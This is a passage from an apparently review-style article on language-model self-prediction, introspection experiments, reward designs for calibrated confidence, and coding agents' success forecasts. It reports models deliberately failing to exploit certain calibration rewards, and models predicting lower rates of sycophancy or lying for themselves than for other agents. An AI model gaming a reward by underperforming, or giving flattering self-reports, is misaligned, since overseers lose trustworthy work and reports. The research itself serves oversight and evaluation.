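Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference cannot come from one being more capable in general. In a separate test, more examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

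Two further results suggest that the models were using more than the examples. In one, models had to predict how often their answers would have a given property. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, not these proportions. Yet on a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between predicted and actual proportions from 23.0 to 8.7, while the model trained on another's behaviour had a gap of 21.3.

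In the other test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training changed the model's behaviour but included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

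Models did no better than the most-common-answer rule at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suggest that this is because a model cannot simulate a long response internally before writing it. The self-prediction advantage disappeared when models predicted whether they would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

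### Whether similarity explains the advantage

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, but Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a fair comparison needs two very similar models. They tested 21 open models without training them further, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise them.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's internal preference as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model could access its own preferences, its replies should match those preferences better than they match the preferences of a nearly identical model.

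The models' replies matched the internal preferences of a very similar model about as well as their own. On the 294 pairs of sentences where the models disagreed enough to make the test informative, the correlation between replies and internal preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. Some of its texts were random sequences of words, which had no correct continuation that all the models could have learned.

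Song and colleagues also used a regression to test whether a model's replies matched its own preferences better than its similarity to other models would predict. This test alone could miss real self-access. Suppose a model's replies were its own preferences plus unrelated noise, and correlated with those preferences at 0.2. If a twin's preferences correlated with the model's at 0.9, the replies would correlate with the twin's preferences at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Similarity would account for the whole difference, even though the replies came from the model's own preferences. But in that case, the replies should match dissimilar models' preferences only in proportion to their similarity. In the grammar experiment, they matched better than that, which is consistent with the replies drawing on knowledge of English that all the models share.

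The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. He attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned, but sees no evidence that they examine their own processing. He calls the ability self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

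### A definition that counts the cost

In 2025 Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a looser standard. Under it, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model wrote a sentence, then inferred from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

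Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient can also report a fever correctly by reading a thermometer, without introspecting. They repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for sentences in different styles. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. When the researchers compared high and low settings, the models' reports about themselves were no better than chance or than other models' guesses from the same text.

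They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the second-letter questions, an outsider who can run Llama can find the second letter of its answer by letting it write one word, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would answer their questions. For an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, running the model takes far more computation, so a reliable forecast made in a few tokens could meet the stricter standard.

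### Predicting behaviour across many situations

An overseer may care more about how often a model does something, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, than about any one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured such rates for 12 models on nine evaluations, which covered behaviours including sycophancy, misuse and lying under pressure. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated its predictions with the actual rates across situations.

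| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

Removing any reference to the model itself did not make the predictions worse. A model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other tested models. However, where a high rate was harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description. Larger models did not have detectably better self-knowledge.

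A correlation of 0.24 might be good where models differ little from one another. On the capability evaluation, models largely find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. But this share was more than half on some of the agent evaluations, where the models' predictions were still weak.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its self-predictions. It also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training. The gains did not carry over to other evaluations.

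Studies of explanations give mixed evidence of privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own, which showed no sign of privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its later behaviour more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer. But the other models always came from different families, so similarity could account for some of this advantage.

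### Reading a stored result

Comparing models cannot show whether a self-prediction came from a silent run or from a stored result. Lindsey distinguished the two by altering activations. He put a random word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It could have reached that answer by rereading the conversation and considering what it would have said, or by checking a trace of what it had been about to say.

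Lindsey then added a pattern of activations associated with "bread" to the part of the conversation before the inserted word, which made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as its own. Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect. This suggests that the model relies at least partly on stored traces of its earlier processing. Such a trace can help a model report an intention it has already formed, but not the result of reasoning it has not yet done.

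In Lindsey's best-known experiment, a model had to report whether researchers had inserted a "thought" into its activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what this shows. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

1. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
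2. The model must form a representation about its own representations, instead of merely using them.

A program that sounds an alarm whenever activations become unusually large would meet the first condition but not the second. To test Lindsey's interpretation, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not edit its activations directly. Open models that had seemed to detect inserted thoughts often reported one in these trials too. These models also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when given both as options. They may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models.

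Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues accept that a silent run would give a model privileged access on the second-letter questions, but they do not accept that it would meet the second condition. An overseer who only wants to know what a model will do has less reason to insist on that condition, because an accurate silent run would be useful whether or not it counts as introspection.

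Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined how accurate self-reports can arise. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character, for example, chose between washing machines according to a weighted sum of five features such as noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers later inferred the weights from the model's choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them.

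After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Between these steps, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this shift made the information available to the parts of the model that produce reports. In a smaller model, training only the early layers also made self-reports more accurate.

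A follow-up experiment compared 32 pairs of models trained on the same new characters. One model in each pair described itself accurately and the other did not. In the accurate models, the components that mattered for making choices overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting them (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate models). This is evidence that the reports drew on the same stored information as the choices. Someone who has that information, in this case the five weights, can predict a great many choices without running the model. But these choices follow a simple formula, and long reasoning may have no comparable summary.

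*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. Each model repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a score calculated from its activations, and was told to raise it. The prompt did not explain the score, and because the text was fixed, the model could not raise the score by writing something different. Four open models showed only small and inconsistent effects. The experiment is at most indirect evidence about self-prediction, because controlling a state is a different task from forecasting a result.

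### Predictions about long reasoning

Few experiments ask a model to predict an answer it would reach only after long reasoning. The closest is part of a benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues gave models 196 difficult ethical dilemmas, each with two options. To estimate how often a model chose each option, they let it reason through each dilemma in writing ten times. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning first, which option they would eventually choose. As a baseline, they also asked for an immediate answer to each dilemma.

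GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answer was. This suggests that a model can anticipate some effects of its own reasoning. However, the researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises confident errors. If a model chooses option A in 60% of its runs with reasoning, an immediate answer that gives A a probability of 99% has a divergence of about 1.18, while a prediction of 50% has a divergence of about 0.02. A model could therefore improve its score just by being less confident, even if it could not predict where its reasoning would lead.

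Naphade and colleagues also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have given a more considered immediate answer instead of forecasting a later one. Across the whole benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but unlike the grammar study, this comparison did not control for similarity.

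*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) examines the course of models' reasoning as well as its outcome, by having them predict the cruxes of their forecasts, the considerations on which each forecast would depend. In one design, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B took turns making the forecasts, predicting the cruxes and extracting the actual cruxes from the finished reasoning. Models had a statistically significant advantage in predicting their own cruxes in only two of six comparisons. The choice of model to extract the cruxes had a larger effect, shifting scores by 6 to 14 percentage points.

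Blandfort and Pawar's study included two evaluations in which agents had to follow a policy through a long interaction. Models given only the opening situation predicted how often they would violate the policy, and these predictions correlated with their actual violation rates at 0.11 and 0.22. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated with those same rates about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. These results give little support to privileged access over long tasks, although the opening situation may contain too little information.

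*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to predict how likely a reasoning model is to give the same answer again. The separate model reads one complete reasoning trace and makes its prediction in a single pass. This takes little compute compared with running the reasoning model repeatedly, but it requires one finished run.

### Why a useful forecast cannot always be exact

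A forecast of a long computation saves time only if it takes less work than the computation. No method can do this for every program and always be right. If a predictor were never wrong about whether a program will print 0 or 1, we could write a program D that runs the predictor on D itself for up to a million steps. D prints the opposite digit if the predictor answers in that time, and 0 if it doesn't. Any answer within a million steps would be wrong, so the predictor must take longer than that.

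D always stops, and any prediction about it made within a million steps is wrong. A predictor that is never wrong must therefore run for more than a million steps on D. D itself needs only about a million, plus the overhead of running one program inside another. The same argument works for any number of steps, so no predictor can be both infallible and much faster than every program it predicts.

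This does not rule out shortcuts for particular computations. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one takes n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result almost immediately. A language model may likewise be able to predict that it will refuse a request, even if it would deliberate for a long time before refusing. But if it could always state in one token the answer it reaches after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it would not need the reasoning to find the answer.

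When no shortcut is available, a forecast made with little computation has to be a probability, and random sampling in the model's reasoning also limits the forecast's accuracy. To show that a model has special insight into its unfinished reasoning, an experiment would need to compare the model's forecast with the best forecast an outsider could make using the same amount of computation. For example, the outsider could run the model with a short limit on its reasoning and use the answer it gives at that point.

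## Training models to report calibrated confidence

A developer can also train a model to state its chance of success, because a checker later determines whether each answer was right. The standard way to train reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), encourages guessing and does nothing to correct overconfidence. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a hard question, its average reward is 0.05 for guessing and 0 for answering "I don't know". If it also states a confidence, its reward is the same whether it writes 5% or 99%.

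### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence r. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

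reward = c − (r − c)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − r)²) − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)².

For any given answer, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by reporting a confidence r equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. Because p² increases with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. An honest report earns 0.36 on average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

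RLCR rewards improvement unevenly across problems. Under RLVR, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the expected reward by 0.01 on any problem. Under RLCR with honest confidence reports, it raises the expected reward by about 0.018 when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.9, but by only 0.002 when p is 0.1. RLCR therefore gives little incentive to improve on problems that the model nearly always fails.

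Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect such rewards to an exam proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct, p, is above the threshold t. If the model must state its confidence r before it knows t, and the examiner counts its answer only if r is above t, a model that understates its confidence misses exams worth taking, while one that overstates it enters exams where it should expect to lose points. Averaging the exam score over thresholds with weight 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed bonuses, every reward that encourages both honesty and best effort is an average of this kind.

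### When failing on purpose pays

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can make deliberate failure profitable. A correct answer then earns 1 + ln r and a wrong one earns ln(1 − r). Honest reporting is still best for a given answer, and it earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. A model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which gets a reward of 0. This holds whenever its best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correctness entirely removes this problem for the logarithmic score, because its penalty changes too steeply near p = 0.

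With squared error, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the weight on the penalty. RLCR weights the two equally, so its penalty is as large as it can safely be. If the weight on the squared error were 2, an honest report would earn p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative below p = 0.5, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. With no bonus, failing is best unless the model can be certain of success. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

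A model trained with the logarithmic reward on a game of predicting random draws learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, the same reward lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues found deliberate failure on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs randomly removed, and they divided the questions by difficulty.

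| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. On one set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another set the doubled penalty made little difference. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when a model exploits such a reward.

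A theoretically safe reward can also reduce accuracy. Training with a reward that weights every exam threshold equally produced 33% accuracy on the easier problems of the first mathematics set, compared with 53% when training rewarded correctness alone. When the probability p of a correct answer is small, an honest model's expected reward is only about p²/2, half as much as under RLCR, so the incentive to attempt difficult problems may have been too weak.

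### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question depends on two paragraphs, and they removed zero, one or both so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct.

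| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLVR with classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR results are what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence. RLCR improved both average calibration and discrimination between right and wrong answers. Both gains carried over to the other sets, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but always stating 62% confidence would have scored about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing overconfidence.

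After training on mathematics, RLCR's advantage over the classifier was smaller. Both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, and the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR had the higher AUROC on other subjects, at 0.60 against 0.55.

The written analysis of possible errors contributed less to calibration than the reward did. On HotpotQA, telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

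Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence in different answers was consistent. If a question has one correct answer, the confidence a model gives to different answers across several attempts should add up to at most 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so it could express high confidence in contradictory answers.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

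RLCR trains only the confidence stated after the answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay and colleagues also train a forecast made before the reasoning starts. The model states r₁, reasons, answers, and then states r₂. It attempts each problem 32 times, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. The reward for each attempt is the sum of four parts:

- 1 if the answer is correct;
- 1 if the response follows the required format;
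- 1 − (r₁ − s)² for the forecast before reasoning;
- 1 − (r₂ − c)² for the confidence after answering.

Training all the parts together from the start made r₁ collapse to a handful of values, so CALIBER begins with a warm-up that rewards only the first forecast and the format. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps for a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 steps for one with 30 billion. All training used mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results on similar problems for CALIBER, scored on r₂, and for simplified versions of earlier methods trained in the same way.

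| Confidence and its training target | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RLVR) | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| After answering, own outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After answering, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After answering, average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before reasoning, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
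| Before and after (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER was clearly best at 7B. At 30B, its lead in ECE was negligible, and two other methods discriminated slightly better. CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points below RLVR's at 7B and 1.6 points below at 30B. Finlay and colleagues used this test set to choose which stage of each training run to report, which probably makes all the results look better than they should. They don't report how much results varied between runs.

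They did not select on the other three test sets, which makes those a fairer comparison. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| ECE on new subjects | 7B, best other method | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, best other method | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

CALIBER improved average calibration in five of the six cases. It did not improve discrimination, since its AUROC tied with the best other method's in one case and was lower in the rest.

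These scores do not cover the forecast made before reasoning, but Finlay and colleagues report the average forecast separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these by accuracy gives the overall averages.

| Test set | 7B before | 7B after | 7B accuracy | 30B before | 30B after | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75% | 77% | 78% | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| GPQA | 52% | 43% | 38% | 89% | 59% | 58% |
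| TriviaQA | 59% | 71% | 63% | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 37% | 35% | 5% | 88% | 45% | 5% |

Before reasoning, the 30B model predicted about 90% on every set, including one where it answered only 5% of the questions correctly. On GPQA, its average forecast was 89.0% before correct answers and 88.8% before wrong ones. Its confidence then fell by 30 points on average. This predictable drop violates the martingale property. The 7B model did better on mathematics, where it predicted 79% before correct answers and 63% before wrong ones. So the evidence that CALIBER produces useful forecasts of unfinished reasoning is limited to the smaller model on familiar problems.

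### Whether the choice of target matters

Under squared error, r₁ has the same optimum whether it is trained on a single outcome or on the success rate over 32 attempts. Finlay and colleagues argue for the success rate on the grounds that the model has not yet produced a particular answer and that a single outcome would create a mismatch. If p is the model's chance of solving the problem, the expected Brier score against a single outcome is (r₁ − p)² + p(1 − p). Using the success rate divides the second term by 32, so both penalties are smallest at r₁ = p, but the noise at p = 0.5 falls from 0.25 to about 0.008. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove a similar result about the optimum for mixtures of the two targets and for any strictly proper scoring rule.

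For r₂, the targets have different optima. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time but can tell that its current solution has a 90% chance of being right. It should report 0.9. But a formula in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) implies that if the model were trained on its success rate over 32 attempts, its optimal report would be about 0.51.

The target for r₁ could also matter because, in this comparison, each attempt's total reward affects every token in it, including the reasoning. If the algorithm scored r₁ against the attempt's own outcome, then, ignoring r₂, success would earn 1 − (1 − r₁)² and failure would earn −r₁², a difference of 2r₁. Success would earn 1.8 more than failure after a forecast of 0.9, but only 0.4 more after a forecast of 0.2. A pessimistic forecast would therefore weaken the incentive to solve the problem and could make failure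 more likely. Using the shared success rate as the target largely avoids this, because one attempt changes that rate by only 1/32. Applying each reward only to the relevant part of the text would avoid it too, but Finlay and colleagues left this out of all the methods to keep the comparison simple.

An ablation of CALIBER swaps the targets, so that r₁ learns from the single outcome and r₂ from the success rate. On mathematics, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER at 7B (an expected calibration error, or ECE, of 0.024 against 0.028) but worse at 30B (0.087 against 0.022). CALIBER had a lower ECE in all six tests on new subjects.

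This supports the choice of target for r₂ but provides little evidence about r₁. The swap changes both targets at once, and the scores cover only r₂. The training schedules may also differ, since Finlay and colleagues describe 400 steps of first-stage training for the swapped version, whereas CALIBER's warm-up at 30B took 100 steps. A direct test would change only the target for r₁ and then score r₁.

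Fan and colleagues provide some evidence on noise, but only for confidence stated after the answer. With eight attempts per problem, a target halfway between the outcome and the success rate has about a third of the variance of the outcome alone. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.101 with the outcome, 0.094 with the halfway target and 0.130 with the success rate. On programming problems, it was 0.034, 0.052 and 0.054. Each setting was run only once, and the results show no clear benefit from reducing the variance. CALIBER's warm-up may have helped for another reason, since it gave the model a wider range of confidence values before the main training.

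### Confidence stuck on a few values

Wang and colleagues found that three open models rarely express doubt before this kind of training. Fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also received high confidence. Reinforcement learning has difficulty correcting this because it learns only from reports that the model actually produces. In a simplified model with a fixed list of possible reports, the strength of the push on report i is

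πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of making that report, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all reports. If the model states 30% once in a thousand responses, the push towards 30% is about a thousandth of the reward advantage, however large that advantage is.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model switched between a few high confidence values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model used a wide range of confidence values, perhaps because missing paragraphs gave it an obvious reason for doubt.

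Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each problem and replace the stated confidence in each response with the average of that response's outcome and the problem's success rate. They then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The model learns to reproduce the confidence in all the examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

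Applying CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For RLCR, on eight mathematics sets, the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight sets from other subjects, the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but the AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced the ECE on other subjects but also lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. This suggests that a wider range of confidence values is not enough for good discrimination on unfamiliar questions.

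A model loses some of its information about which answers are correct when it writes its confidence as a number. Fan and colleagues showed this by averaging the possible confidence values, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to each digit, instead of using the digit it sampled. For a model trained with correctness rewards on mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training. The ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, because averaging does not remove overconfidence.

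### Training the number directly

CREDO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, avoids sampling a number altogether. They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, a program reads the model's probabilities for the two tokens and computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This confidence value can be anything between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's internal numbers, so the training program can calculate how to adjust those numbers to reduce the squared error. With a sampled number, the program must instead try different reports and compare their rewards. CREDO uses the halfway target described above. When training the model to answer, it also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence.

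Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times on each subject and tested it on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | RLCR ECE | CREDO ECE | RLCR AUROC | CREDO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.831 | 0.933 |
| Code | Code | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.815 | 0.850 |
| Code | Mathematics | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.815 | 0.855 |

CREDO improved both average calibration and discrimination, although the difference in ECE when training and testing on code was within the variation between runs. The advantage remained when models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. Models trained on mathematics and tested on code had an ECE of 0.138 with CREDO and 0.228 with RLCR. Mathematics and code problems are related, and a program can check the answers to both, so this is an easier change of domain than from mathematics to trivia.

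The direct gradient accounts for much of the improvement in calibration. In a single run on mathematics, training the same two-token confidence through rewards alone gave an ECE of 0.262, compared with 0.094 for the full method, CREDO. A small separate predictor, attached to a model trained only for correctness, did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902. On code, the predictor's ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO. CREDO's accuracy was higher than the separate predictor's in both subjects, but most of that advantage disappeared when Fan and colleagues removed the extra weight on surprising outcomes.

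### Building caution into the reward

Another way to reduce overconfidence is to penalise it more heavily than underconfidence. RLCR penalises overstating p by 0.2 as much, in expectation, as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues designed safe rewards that penalise one error more than the other. In most of their tests, models became less overconfident as the relative penalty for overconfidence increased.

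Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, introduce caution in a less obvious way. Their model states two numbers, a confidence a in its answer and a confidence b in its reasoning. The reward is the same as in RLCR, minus an extra penalty:

- λ₁(a − b)² if the answer is correct;
- λ₂b² if it is wrong.

They intend this to keep the model from being confident in answers that rest on poor reasoning. But the reward uses only the correctness of the final answer, so it contains no separate evidence about the reasoning, and the extra penalty shifts the best report away from p. With both weights set to 1, the expected reward is highest when

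a = p / (1 + p(1 − p)) and b = pa.

Honest reporting is no longer optimal. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the reports that maximize expected reward are a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Failing on purpose still does not help, because the maximum expected reward increases with the chance of being right.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and compared RL-ARC with RLCR on six test sets from other subjects. ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16 with RL-ARC for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.28 to 0.19 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for the Llama model. For those last two models, the lower ECE may simply reflect lower confidence on subjects where RLCR left them overconfident.

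## Confidence reports from agents to their overseers

The models in the training experiments mostly answered one question at a time. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools to search the web, edit files or run commands, and its overseer may want to know early whether the work is likely to succeed. Before a coding agent has opened the relevant files, much of its uncertainty is empirical. Once it has read the code and written a patch (a set of changes to a program), it has most of the facts that determine whether the patch works. Its remaining uncertainty is then logical, except for its uncertainty about what the hidden tests check.

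### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported bug in a codebase. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it stated the probability that it would succeed with the calls it had left.

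Every model was overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Average confidence would have stayed level if the models had satisfied the martingale property. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

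In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a second agent built on the same model to forecast the first agent's success. They used 100 harder tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. The second agent could read files but could not run code or tests. Depending on the version, it saw only the task and the original code, a record of the work so far, or the finished patch. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before forecasting.

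| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The forecasts for Claude fell below its actual success rate, then rose by 44 points when the forecaster saw a finished patch. The low forecasts before that point did not help predict failure, because average confidence was nearly the same for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures.

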